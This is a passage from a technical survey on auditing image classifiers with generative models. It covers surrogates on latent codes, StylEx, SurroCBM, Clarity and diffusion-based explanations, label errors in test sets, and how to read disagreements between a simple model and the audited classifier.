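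All of this requires the classifier's gradients, but Detect also has an option for black-box classifiers. It slightly changes each of the thousands of style coordinates, one at a time, and queries the classifier after each change. In Chen and colleagues' tests on faces, this took about 140 seconds, compared with under six seconds using gradients. The coordinates it selected lowered the classifier's score by only 0.06 on average, while those selected by two gradient methods lowered it by 0.51 and 0.58. An auditor who can only query the classifier may do better using a surrogate, as LIMI does.

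### Proposing a test and explaining a classifier

If LIMI's flat boundary is in the wrong place, the classifier usually gives both versions of a row the same label, and LIMI discards them. The mistake wastes a few queries without producing a false finding of unfairness. An auditor who used the same boundary to explain the Credit network would not have this safeguard. The boundary fits so loosely that its weights are an unreliable guide to what the network uses.

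The serious errors in a search are the failures it misses, which are hard to count because the auditor would need to know every failure beforehand. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) made such a count possible in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*. They described dogs by weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint, which gave 1,032 sensible combinations, and generated 50 images of each with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. A classifier that was over 99% accurate on ordinary photographs then classified each image as showing a dog or not. Generating the images took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

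Using the complete results, they simulated a search that tests one combination at a time. A Lasso, a linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero, predicts the accuracy for every untested combination, and these predictions determine which one to test next. After testing about 40% of the combinations, the search had found all of the worst 10%, whereas a random search would have found about 40% of that group. The Lasso has the same role as LIMI's boundary but uses attributes in words instead of latent codes.

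This success depends on failures having common causes. If white dogs and snow each lower the accuracy, the Lasso can predict low accuracy for a white dog in snow before anyone tests that combination. But if the classifier fails on a single combination whose attributes are harmless in other combinations, the predicted accuracy will look normal, and the search may stop before reaching it. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a combination that is difficult for different reasons than the others.

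They also found that editing a prompt could change more than intended. Nearly all the images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night were cartoons, but the cartoon style disappeared when they replaced rain with snow in the prompt. An auditor comparing the classifier's accuracy on these two sets would measure the combined effect of weather and cartoon style.

Some searches don't use a simple model. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* describes a 2025 method that repeatedly varies and selects a GAN's latent codes to find images that a classifier gets wrong or finds ambiguous. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, mixed StyleGAN codes and adjusted the mixture by binary search. On digits, clothes and small photographs, this revealed more faults than random truncation, which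 pulls codes towards the average by varying amounts, and produced more valid and more diverse images. If the classifier gives different labels at the two ends of a line between codes, binary search can locate a change of label to within about a thousandth of the line's length in ten queries. These methods avoid the errors of a surrogate, but they can't test images that the generator can't produce.

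A search can also help explain a classifier's behaviour. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a text prompt until a diffusion model produces images that strongly activate a chosen class. A vision-language model then uses captions of those images to write a report on the classifier's likely biases. An auditor can test a claim in the report, such as that the classifier relies on a background of water, by changing the background in other images and querying the classifier again. The method needs gradients through the classifier, so it does not suit an auditor who can only send queries.

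An auditor who wants to cover every case in a region needs a proof instead of a search. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, propose unit tests such as "the label stays the same while the face turns by up to 30 degrees". They take a range of values for one latent coordinate and work through the network layer by layer to calculate the lowest and highest values its outputs could reach. If the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest for every other class, no code in the range can change the label.

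A proof for an existing black-box classifier would require a generator that changes only the angle of a face, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption. Bounds calculated through the generated pixels would also be too loose to be useful, so the researchers train the classifier and the generative model with a shared encoder and calculate the bounds directly from the latent code. The proof then covers all the codes in the range, but only for a classifier designed this way from the start.

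## Latent codes learned with the classifier's help

Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained the classifier and the generative model together. An auditor usually receives a finished classifier and can't retrain it, but can use its outputs to train the generative model. The aim is a latent code that includes the details the classifier responds to, some of which a generator trained only on images, like the StyleGAN for knee X-rays, might leave out.

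### A few factors that carry the answer

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide the latent code into two parts. A few factors, $z_c$, should control the classifier's answer, and the others, $z_s$, should account for everything else in the image. Training looks for the generator G that maximises

$$I(z_c; Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(G(z_c, z_s)),\, p(x)\big).$$

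Y is the classifier's output on a generated image. D is high when the generated images are distributed like real ones, and λ sets the weight given to D. For images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, with its usual training objective as D.

The first term, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing $z_c$ reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose a classifier labels half of the generated digits "three" and half "eight", so that the uncertainty is one bit. If every value of $z_c$ makes one of the two answers 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so $z_c$ carries 0.53 bits of information about Y.

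"Causal" refers to the path from a factor through the generated image to the classifier's output. The factors are independent, so one can experiment by changing $z_c$ while $z_s$ stays fixed and querying the classifier. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the mutual information then equals an established measure of causal influence. They add that mutual information in general measures only correlation, so the causal reading depends on their modelling decisions.

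The word doesn't mean that the factor causes the disease or even predicts the true label. It also doesn't mean that the factor corresponds to a single visible property, because one factor can change several at once, as an edit to a knee X-ray can.

To choose the number of factors, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first train for realism alone and add factors until the fit stops improving. They then convert the factors from $z_s$ to $z_c$ one at a time, raising λ after each step to restore the fit, and stop when the information levels off.

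The weight λ also affects what the factors show. In one artificial example, a classifier gives a positive answer only if two measurements are both high. With a small λ, both factors learn the direction in which the two measurements rise together, because this changes the answer most. With a larger λ, they learn different directions. An auditor who sets λ too low may therefore get two factors that show the same thing.

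On handwritten threes and eights, one causal factor turned a three into an eight, while the other seven changed properties such as thickness and slant without affecting the classifier's answer. This explanation is much shorter than one with 512 weights. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replaced one factor at a time with a random value. The classifier's accuracy fell sharply for the two causal factors and hardly at all for the other four. But training had selected the causal factors for their influence on the classifier, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked and carried over to new images.

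The method requires the classifier's probabilities and gradients. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that explanations can give false assurances of fairness. They add that this criticism may apply especially to their own method because it relies on neural networks that are themselves hard to understand.

### StylEx: the classifier's output as an input

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, train a StyleGAN2 to explain one particular classifier. Their system, StylEx, trains an encoder, a generator and a discriminator together. The generator receives the image's code and also the classifier's output on that image:

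$$\hat{x} = G\big(E(x), f(x)\big).$$

Here f(x) stands for the classifier's probabilities. Besides the usual penalties for unrealistic images and poor reconstructions, training adds a classifier loss,

$$D_{KL}\big(f(\hat{x})\,\|\,f(x)\big),$$

which is zero when the classifier gives the reconstruction the same probabilities as the original. Without this loss, a generator trained on retinal images might omit small signs of disease, because they take up few pixels and contribute little to the other penalties.

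After training, StylEx searches for style coordinates that raise the score of a chosen class, such as "dog", on images to which the classifier gives another label. It raises and lowers each coordinate, redraws the image and queries the classifier. It discards a coordinate if both changes increase the average score, then selects the remaining coordinate with the largest average effect. It sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest, so that later coordinates can explain images that earlier ones do not. To explain a single image, it can combine coordinates until the classifier's label changes.

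Lang and colleagues measured how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the label, using 1,000 images for each classifier. They ran the same search on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier.

| What the classifier distinguishes | Labels changed, trained without the classifier | Labels changed, trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
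| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinas with and without macular oedema | 0.0% | 100% |

Using the classifier to learn the latent codes made almost no difference for faces, presumably because any good face generator can already produce glasses and hair. It was essential for retinas, because without it the classifier labeled every generated retina healthy, and no edit could produce the disease.

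To test whether people could recognise the changes, Lang and colleagues showed them two animations of one coordinate, then two more, only one of which showed the same coordinate. Participants picked the right one 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves, compared with 50% for guessing. With coordinates that Wu and colleagues' earlier method selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2, the figures were 78%, 85%, 65% and 91%. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's coordinates, the descriptions all shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top age coordinate.

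These results show that people can tell the coordinates apart and name them. But the study did not include the retinal images, where the classifier's help mattered most. For those, Lang and colleagues compared the top coordinates with known signs of disease. Even when people agree on a name, the named property may not have caused the change in the classifier's output, because the edit may also have changed something less noticeable, as with Detect.

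Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found StylEx difficult to reproduce because of its computing time and gaps in the published information. Another replication titled *[Re] Explaining in Style* rebuilt the method at a lower resolution and ran a study with 54 users. It supported the original claims, though people could identify the attributes only "to a certain degree". The images became less realistic as more coordinates changed, so a label that changes only after ten edits is weaker evidence than one that changes after one.

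### SurroCBM: concepts and decision trees learned together

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds a surrogate, which StylEx lacks, and trains it together with the latent code. An encoder turns the image into a few numbers, which the paper calls concepts, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each black-box classifier, a small decision tree predicts the classifier's output from the concepts. Each node in these "soft" trees converts a weighted sum of concepts into a probability of going left or right, so that training can adjust the weights gradually.

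Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}.$$

The first is the loss of a variational autoencoder. The second measures how much the trees' predictions differ from the classifiers' and needs only the classifiers' outputs. The third penalises large trees, trees that use many concepts, and statistical dependence between concepts.

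The mask is a table of zeros and ones that records which concepts each classifier's tree may use. Two classifiers share a concept if both have a one in its row, and a concept is distinct to a classifier if only that classifier has a one there. The penalty on the mask removes concepts that a tree doesn't need. In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues used four classifiers and images of three handwritten digits, each a 0, 1 or 5. For the classifier that checks whether the second and third digits are equal, the mask kept two of the six concepts. When the researchers varied these two concepts and decoded the results, one changed the second digit and the other changed the third.

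After the first round of training, the model generates more data for itself. It samples values for the concepts that a classifier's tree uses, combines each set with many random values for the other concepts, decodes the results into images and queries the classifier. An auditor can choose the values for the tree's concepts to focus on cases of interest. Pan and colleagues report the results below as "accuracy", which they define only loosely but present as evidence of fidelity.

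| What the classifier predicts | Concepts used | Nodes in the tree | Before generated data | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 2 | 93.61% | 95.96% |
| Whether the number is odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.93% | 95.32% |
| Whether the second and third digits are equal | 2 | 8 | 88.23% | 94.47% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.61% | 73.20% |

Pan and colleagues attribute the low figure for the sum to its ten possible answers. The three digits determine the sum, so three concepts could contain all the information needed to predict it, but trees are poorly suited to addition. Many disagreements on this task would therefore come from the tree's limits rather than from anything unusual in the classifier.

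The evidence comes only from digit images, on tasks where the researchers already knew the correct concepts. They also observed that a tree can learn poor rules if its training starts from unlucky values.

### Agreement built in by training

In the methods of the earlier sections, the surrogate could use only what the encoder happened to record. In SurroCBM, the fidelity loss also trains the encoder, so the encoder can learn to copy the classifier. If one coordinate of the code holds the classifier's score, a tree with a single threshold will match the classifier on every image. The tree is easy to read, but the auditor learns nothing from it, because the encoder computes the score. Requiring the code to reconstruct the image does not prevent this, since the code can store the score alongside the information needed for reconstruction.

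StylEx passes the classifier's score f(x) into the style coordinates even more directly, by computing them from the code E(x) and f(x) with linear transformations. A linear model can therefore probably recover f(x) from the styles, and a logistic regression fitted to them could reach nearly perfect fidelity without using any other information about the image. An auditor should fit the regression to E(x) alone, although E(x) may contain too little information, because training puts less pressure on the encoder to record what the generator already gets from f(x).

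The reconstruction gap is also less informative when training has minimised it, as in Dravid and colleagues' search, which rewarded codes that kept the classifier's output the same. The gap can shrink because the generator has learned to draw the lesions in a retina, or because it has learned to add a faint pattern that affects the classifier but that people overlook.

Suppose a classifier labels 300 of 1,000 retinal images "diseased", and a doctor can see lesions in all 300. A generator trained without the classifier reconstructs every retina as healthy, so the reconstruction gap is 30%. With the classifier loss added to training, 290 of the 300 reconstructions keep their label and the gap falls to 1%. But the doctor can see lesions in only 180 of those 290 reconstructions. The classifier still labels the other 110 "diseased", even though they show no visible lesions.

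An easier preliminary check is to run a second, independently trained classifier on the reconstructions. A pattern tuned to one network may have little effect on another, so if only the audited classifier still detects the disease, the auditor has reason to suspect such a pattern.

Training the code with the classifier's help also changes how an auditor can find a shortcut. If the classifier relies on a scanner setting that an ordinary code leaves out, the surrogate's predictions will differ from the classifier's on some images, and a reviewer will examine them. A code trained with the classifier's help may record the setting. The predictions then match, and nobody examines those images unless the auditor decodes changes to each coordinate and recognises the setting in one of them.

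An auditor can reduce the problem by fitting the same surrogate to both kinds of code. If fidelity is 84% with ordinary codes and 97% with codes trained on the classifier's outputs, the images to study are those that account for the difference. The extra information in the second kind of code may be a real sign of disease that the ordinary encoder lost, or something that no reviewer can name.

Pan and colleagues also ran a test in which the encoder could not have copied the classifier. They froze the encoder and decoder and fitted only new trees and mask entries to two classifiers that had not been used in training. The results were 92% for a task that needed one concept and 67% for a task that needed three. So at least one concept was useful for classifiers other than those used to learn it.

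### A linear link from inside the classifier

An auditor with access to the classifier's internals can connect it to a generator without retraining either. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) did this with StyleGAN-XL, which can generate images of every ImageNet class. They generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, ran a ResNet-50 on them and recorded the 2,048 activations in its penultimate layer. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each image's latent code w from these activations.

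This regression predicts the code from the classifier's activations, whereas a surrogate predicts the classifier's answer from the code. An auditor can therefore change one activation, predict the new code and generate an image from it. On generated test images, the predicted codes were much closer to the true codes than the codes of randomly chosen images were, though this is an easy standard to beat.

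Wehrheim and colleagues varied each of the 2,048 activations separately and ran the classifier on the redrawn images. Some activations changed the probability of a dog breed by more than 0.15 on average, and one that affected the probabilities of several breeds altered visible properties such as colour and snout length. No single activation had much effect on the probability of Border Collie, which suggests that the network recognises this breed by a combination of features.

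Wehrheim and colleagues also changed many activations at once to move an image towards another breed. The images just before and just after the label changed looked identical, although the classifier's probability had jumped. Images at the boundary may therefore be too similar to explain the change, and the researchers instead measured the size and brightness of parts such as ears along the whole path.

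The link has no fidelity loss that could build in agreement, but it cannot extend what the generator can draw. If the classifier responds to a texture that StyleGAN-XL never produces, changing the corresponding activation will not make the texture appear. An auditor can look for such omissions by feeding the changed activations directly into the classifier's final layer and comparing the output with the classifier's output on the redrawn image.

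Wehrheim and colleagues used only generated images, and fitted the link only to those that the network had classified correctly. An audit for errors would also need misclassified images. The method does not yet work for vision transformers, whose internal representations, unlike W, are tied to regions of the image.

### The move to diffusion models

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) transfers StylEx's design to a diffusion autoencoder, partly because GANs are unstable to train. It appends the classifier's score to the semantic code and uses StylEx's classifier loss. It then trains small neural networks to find several directions in the latent space that each have a similar effect on every image and differ from one another. The method keeps the directions that change the classifier's score most.

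One classifier separates untreated breast cancer cells from cells treated with the drug Latrunculin B. The edits towards "treated" showed three changes. One removed the cytoplasm and most of the cells, one removed the cytoplasm but left nuclei in place, and one moved the nuclei closer together. An auditor could test each change separately.

Bourou and colleagues found that their classifiers remained accurate on the reconstructed images, and took this as a sign that the images contained no artificial patterns that could alter the classifiers' decisions. This inference is weak because the classifier loss rewards reconstructions that preserve the classifier's original output, and a hidden pattern could do that as well as a faithful copy of the cell.

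A different method with the same name uses an existing text-to-image model instead of training a generative model. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025), a vision-language model lists the attributes of a subject, from broad ones such as a bird's beak to narrow ones such as a curved beak. The text-to-image model edits each attribute in a set of photographs, and the method measures the average change in the classifier's score. It tests narrower attributes only where the broad ones have a large effect. With a classifier of cats and dogs, adding a collar raised the score for "dog", possibly because collars were more common on dogs than on cats in the training photographs.

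In a user study with bird images, participants identified the edited attribute 88.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for StylEx and 53% for Grad-CAM. Each edit started from a written name, which probably made it easier to recognise. The method does not build in agreement with the classifier, but it can find only attributes that the vision-language model lists and the image model can draw, so it would miss a classifier's reliance on a faint texture that nobody has a word for.

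## Simple models trained on the true labels

A comparison model fitted to the true labels, instead of the classifier's answers, is most useful in an audit if it is nearly as accurate as the classifier. If it makes many more mistakes than the classifier, those mistakes will cause most of the disagreements that the reviewer sees.

### Accuracy of simple models on latent codes

The loss of accuracy can be very small on photographs of faces. *Img2Tab* (Song, Shyn and Kim, 2023) converts each photograph into StyleGAN's style coordinates and puts these in a table with one row per image and one column per coordinate. It then classifies the rows with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. There are too many trees for a person to follow, but XGBoost ranks the coordinates by importance, and the generator can redraw a face with one coordinate raised or lowered.

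Most of the thousands of coordinates have nothing to do with any given class. To measure how relevant coordinate k is, Song and colleagues rescale it to a standard deviation of 1, separate the positive images from the negative ones, and compute the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of values:

$$W_k = \int \big|F_k^{+}(t) - F_k^{-}(t)\big|\,dt.$$

Here $F_k^{+}(t)$ is the share of positive images with a value below t, and $F_k^{-}(t)$ is the same share for negative images. The result is the average distance by which one group's values would have to move to match the other's. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If a make-up coordinate has the same spread for women and men but their averages differ by 1.5, the distance is 1.5.

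Song and colleagues used this distance to choose a type of classifier. For each type, they averaged the distances of the five coordinates it ranked as most important, and XGBoost had the highest average on every task. They conclude that XGBoost finds the coordinates that are both the most relevant and the most interpretable. The distance supports only the claim about relevance, because it is calculated from codes and labels, without anyone judging the images. A coordinate that controlled a scanner setting could have a large distance. The measure also treats each coordinate separately, so it would miss two coordinates that predict the class only in combination.

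The table compares Img2Tab's accuracy on the CelebA photographs with that of two of the five convolutional networks in the study.

| Attribute | Img2Tab | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 97.85% | 97.04% | 98.10% |
| Perceived age | 87.44% | 87.27% | 88.01% |
| Eyeglasses | 99.23% | 99.01% | 99.43% |
| Bangs | 94.88% | 95.39% | 96.02% |

Faces are an easier test than medical images, because StyleGAN generates them well and these attributes are easy to see. Atad and colleagues fitted linear models to the 512 numbers of a diffusion autoencoder's semantic code for medical images, and compared them with a DenseNet121 trained from scratch on the same images. The figures are AUCs against the true labels.

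| Task | Linear layer | Linear support vector machine | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral fracture (CT) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Degenerated spinal disc (MRI) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (retinal photographs) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Swelling around a brain tumour (MRI) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Atad and colleagues call the results on the last three tasks comparable to the network's. For brain swelling, where the dataset had only 484 scans, the network did no better than guessing, so matching it means little. For the discs, they also report F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.93 for the linear models. But 85% of the labelled discs count as degenerated, and a model that called every disc degenerated would score 0.92 on such a mix. The fracture result is more convincing because the network did very well and the linear layer came close to it.

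On the same task, the support vector machine's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.74 when it was fitted to StyleGAN2 codes instead of the diffusion autoencoder's. Reconstructions from the StyleGAN2 codes had mostly lost the fracture cavity.

A simple model and a network can give different answers even when they are equally accurate. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Decision Reasoning*, predicted which of 566 hospital patients with COVID-19 would die within ten days. They encoded four CT slices per patient with a diffusion autoencoder. One linear layer then computed two features from each slice, and a second layer combined the eight features into a score. Together, the two layers are equivalent to a single weighted sum of 2,048 numbers, but eight features are easier to inspect than 2,048 weights.

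This model and a DenseNet-121 both had an AUC of 0.79 and an accuracy of 71% on the test set, which held a fifth of the patients. The linear model identified 71% of the deaths and 71% of the survivors, and the network identified 65% and 76%. So the two must disagree on at least 6% of the patients who died and 5% of those who survived. That is about six patients in a test set of this size, but the true number could be much higher.

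### Clean edits that describe another classifier

Classifiers trained on latent codes also tend to produce better counterfactual images, meaning edited images that receive a different label. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, encoded handwritten digits as 16 numbers with a variational autoencoder and trained small neural networks on the codes. To turn a five into a one, they start from its code z and search for a code z' that minimises

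$$\ell\big(C(z'), y'\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z'),$$

where C is the classifier trained on codes, y' is the new label, and d keeps z' close to z. The search stops when the probability of "one" reaches 99%. In the full method, C is an ensemble of networks. An earlier method, REVISE, also searches the latent space, but it decodes each candidate and submits the image to an ordinary image classifier f:

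$$\ell\big(f(G(z')), y'\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x, G(z')\big).$$

REVISE turned an image of a five into a shape that looked like no digit, although the image classifier assigned "one" a probability of at least 99%. Clarity's version of the same edit looked much more like a one. Using an ensemble of 50 image classifiers in REVISE improved the results little or not at all.

To find out why, Theobald and colleagues moved in a straight line from the code of one digit to the code of another and recorded the probability that each classifier assigned to the second digit. This probability rose smoothly with classifiers trained on codes, but with image classifiers it stayed near 0 and then jumped to nearly 1, sometimes with several peaks on the way. They argue that training images are scarce between two classes, so the autoencoder squeezes this region into a thin layer of the latent space. An image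 classifier can place its boundary almost anywhere in that region, so a search that follows it may cross the boundary and stop before the picture resembles the new digit.

Clarity's formula doesn't include the audited classifier f, so replacing f with a different network would not change the images Clarity produces. Theobald and colleagues state that their method can't be used to inspect an external classifier. REVISE's ugly result is more informative for an audit because it reveals a fault in the image classifier, which classifies a meaningless shape as a one with near certainty. Presenting Clarity's clean image as an explanation of that classifier would hide the fault. The clean images are still useful as test cases, since the auditor can run f on them and a reviewer can judge any that f labels unexpectedly.

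Clarity's networks were right on 96% of the test digits, and the image classifiers on about 99%. At those rates, the image classifiers could be wrong in at most a quarter of the cases where the two disagreed.

### When the evidence is in the code but out of reach

A simple model can fail because the latent code lacks the information needed to predict the label, or because the model can't extract that information from the code. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, separated these causes by training classifiers on three versions of the same medical images: the originals, their latent codes, and the reconstructions decoded from those codes. A reconstruction contains no information about the original that its code lacks, so if a classifier trained on reconstructions does better than one trained on codes, missing information can't explain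 the difference.

They tested five autoencoders. Three came from the image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux, and the other two were versions of a medical autoencoder, MedVAE, before and after further training on each dataset. The latent classifier was a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is far more flexible than a logistic regression. The table gives balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each class averaged over the classes, so that rare diseases count as much as common ones. The reconstructions in the third column come from the Flux.2 autoencoder.

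| Dataset | Originals | Reconstructions | Shortfall of latent classifiers against reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, 8 kinds of skin lesion | 74.9% | 75.5% | 18 to 28 points, depending on the autoencoder |
| MIMIC-CXR, 19 chest X-ray findings | 26.3% | 24.7% | 6 to 13 points, depending on the autoencoder |
| CT-RATE, 13 CT findings | 25.5% | 24.2% | 7 points with Flux.2 |
| Cardium, congenital heart disease | 66.9% | 66.6% | 3 points with Flux.2 |

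The latent classifiers did worse in all 20 combinations of autoencoder and dataset, although the differences on Cardium were not statistically significant. Further training of MedVAE made its reconstructions more accurate, raising the average peak signal-to-noise ratio from 29.9 to 38.9 decibels, but the balanced accuracy of the latent classifiers rose only from 37.0% to 37.4%.

MedVAE, before further training, probably lost some diagnostic information from chest X-rays, since balanced accuracy was 20.5% on reconstructions, compared with 26.3% on originals. Dombrowski and colleagues' conclusion that the autoencoders preserve this information is therefore too general. They based it on finding no significant difference between classifiers trained on originals and on reconstructions. Reconstructions may also change the answers of a classifier being audited, because it is already trained and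 can't adapt to their flaws as a network trained on them can.

Dombrowski and colleagues then tried to close the gap by distillation. They trained a teacher network on the reconstructions, and fitted the latent classifier to a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's scores:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(s, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s - t\|^2,$$

where s and t are the scores of the latent classifier and the teacher, y is the true label, and CE is the usual classification loss. After careful tuning, the distilled classifier for Flux.2 codes had an average balanced accuracy of 40.4% over the four datasets, compared with 47.8% on reconstructions. For skin lesions, it reached 64.3%, compared with 75.5%. Adding noise to the codes during training left the average at 40.1% but raised the mean AUC from 0.727 to 0.754. Dombrowski and colleagues put the remaining gap at 4 to 11 points.

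If an auditor used the audited classifier as the teacher, the comparison model would partly become a surrogate for the classifier and repeat some of its mistakes. A separately trained teacher avoids this direct copying, though it may make many of the same mistakes.

The evidence is hard to extract from the codes, perhaps because no simple formula can do it. If h is an accurate classifier of reconstructions, then h(G(z)) is an equally accurate classifier of codes, but it contains the whole decoder G as well as the network h.

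Suppose a code has two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and the decoder draws a lesion whenever their signs match. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression can classify at most 75% of the images correctly, because a flat boundary can put at most three of the combinations on the correct side. A two-level decision tree can get them all right. But if there are ten such coordinates and the decoder draws a lesion whenever an even number of them are negative, a tree needs 1,024 leaves to classify every image correctly. The decoder can still draw every lesion correctly because it was trained with the encoder to interpret the code.

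Dombrowski and colleagues suspect that real autoencoders may similarly spread the signs of disease over fine spatial patterns and relations between the code's channels. They rule out several other explanations but do not test this one directly. Their comparison also used two different networks, a ResNet-50 for the images and reconstructions and another network for the codes.

Atad and colleagues' linear model nearly succeeded on fractures, which suggests that a diffusion autoencoder's semantic code may be easier to use than the codes in this study. Both studies used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, but their autoencoders, classifiers and tasks differed, so an auditor would have to test this by fitting the same simple model to both kinds of code. Codes also have an advantage when computing time is short. On ImageNet, with 24 hours on one processor, Dombrowski and colleagues' latent classifier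 reached 63.0%, or 71.1% with distillation, while the image classifier reached 45.9%.

### Four readings of a disagreement

With two classes, exactly one of the two models matches the recorded label of a flagged image. If the simple model matches it, either the classifier or the label is wrong. If the classifier matches it, the simple model may be too weak, the latent code may be missing the evidence, or the label may be wrong. The reviewer should check the label first, because the other checks depend on a correct label.

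| Reading | Check | Result that supports the reading |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Show several experts the original image, without its label or either model's answer | They agree on a different label |
| The complex classifier is wrong | Compare both models' answers with the experts' label | Only the simple model's answer matches |
| The code lost the evidence | Show the experts the reconstruction | They find the deciding sign in the original but not in the reconstruction |
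| The simple model is too weak | Fit a more flexible model to the same codes and labels, without this image | The sign is visible in the reconstruction, and the flexible model gives the right answer |

Suppose a classifier detects a vertebral fracture that a linear model fitted to the latent codes misses, and both the recorded label and experts who view the original scan confirm the fracture. If the reconstruction doesn't show the fracture, the auditor needs a better encoder or generator. If it does, the linear model is the likely cause of the miss, and a decision tree or small neural network fitted to the same codes may detect the fracture.

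The last check is unreliable on a single image because a flexible model can be right by luck, so it is better to apply it to all flags of this kind and count how many disappear. If the flexible model fails too, the evidence may still be in the code, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Training a network on the reconstructions, as they did, would help settle whether it is. The experts may also miss a sign that the classifier does detect, in which case the third check can't locate the loss.

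Wrong labels are common enough to check for first. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used models to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels that the workers checked were wrong. In ImageNet, 2,916 of the 5,440 checked labels were wrong, which is about 6% of the set's 50,000 labels. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, only 15 of the 100 checked labels were wrong.

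An image may also have no single correct label. Of the 2,916 wrong ImageNet labels, most workers agreed on the model's proposed label in only 1,428 cases. In the rest, they found both labels present or neither, or did not reach a majority. The workers also sometimes rejected a correct label. Someone auditing an X-ray classifier would need radiologists to check the labels, and should include "no agreement" as a possible outcome.

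The label is worth checking even when the classifier agrees with it, because Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones did. On ImageNet, the small ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%. If the complex classifier matches the label in a flagged case, it may therefore have learned a systematic labelling mistake that the simple model did not. These were all deep networks, so it is uncertain whether a logistic regression on latent codes would resist such mistakes in the same way.

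### How many errors the flags catch

No published study appears to have measured how many of an image classifier's errors are caught by disagreement with a simple model on latent codes. The closest measurements use neural networks in place of the simple model.

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, treated a ResNet-50 as the black box and flagged the ImageNet validation images that another convolutional network, VGG-16, labeled differently. The two networks disagreed on 23.3% of the 50,000 images. ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of the flagged images, which included 57.6% of all its errors. If a person corrected every flagged image, the error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Checking the same number of randomly chosen images would lower it only to 19.3%.

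On the remaining errors, more than 5,000 images, both networks gave the same answer, which differed from the recorded label. Some of these answers may be right, because Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 wrong labels in this image set.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a monitor for a commercial classifier that detects bleeding in the brain. The monitor measures how many of several independently trained networks agree with the classifier. In 1,479 cases (51%), the classifier was right and all the networks agreed with it. In another 848 cases (29%), the classifier was right but only some of the networks agreed. If a hospital sent every case without full agreement to reviewers, they would have to check those 848 correct answers along with any errors the monitor caught. Both the classifier and the monitor made errors on very subtle bleeding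 and on features that closely resembled bleeding.

These figures don't show how well a simple model fitted to latent codes would perform. An auditor can measure this on labelled images, using the arithmetic given earlier.

### Agreement and shortcuts in the labels

When a comparison model agrees with the classifier and both are right, a simple rule on the coarse properties recorded in the code is enough to classify that image. The classifier may use a different rule, since many rules can be enough. Song and colleagues removed each of the four most important coordinates for perceived gender in turn (make-up, hair length, smiling and facial hair) and retrained XGBoost. Its accuracy was between 97.83% and 97.95%, compared with 97.80% with all the coordinates. An auditor could not tell from agreement with any one of these models which features the classifier relies on.

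Smiling is on that list because the women in CelebA smile more often than the men. A convolutional network trained on the same photographs and labels could improve its accuracy by using the same association. If both models label a smiling man "female", they agree, so the audit doesn't flag the error. Training the simple model on the true labels keeps it from copying the classifier, but both models can still learn the same shortcut.

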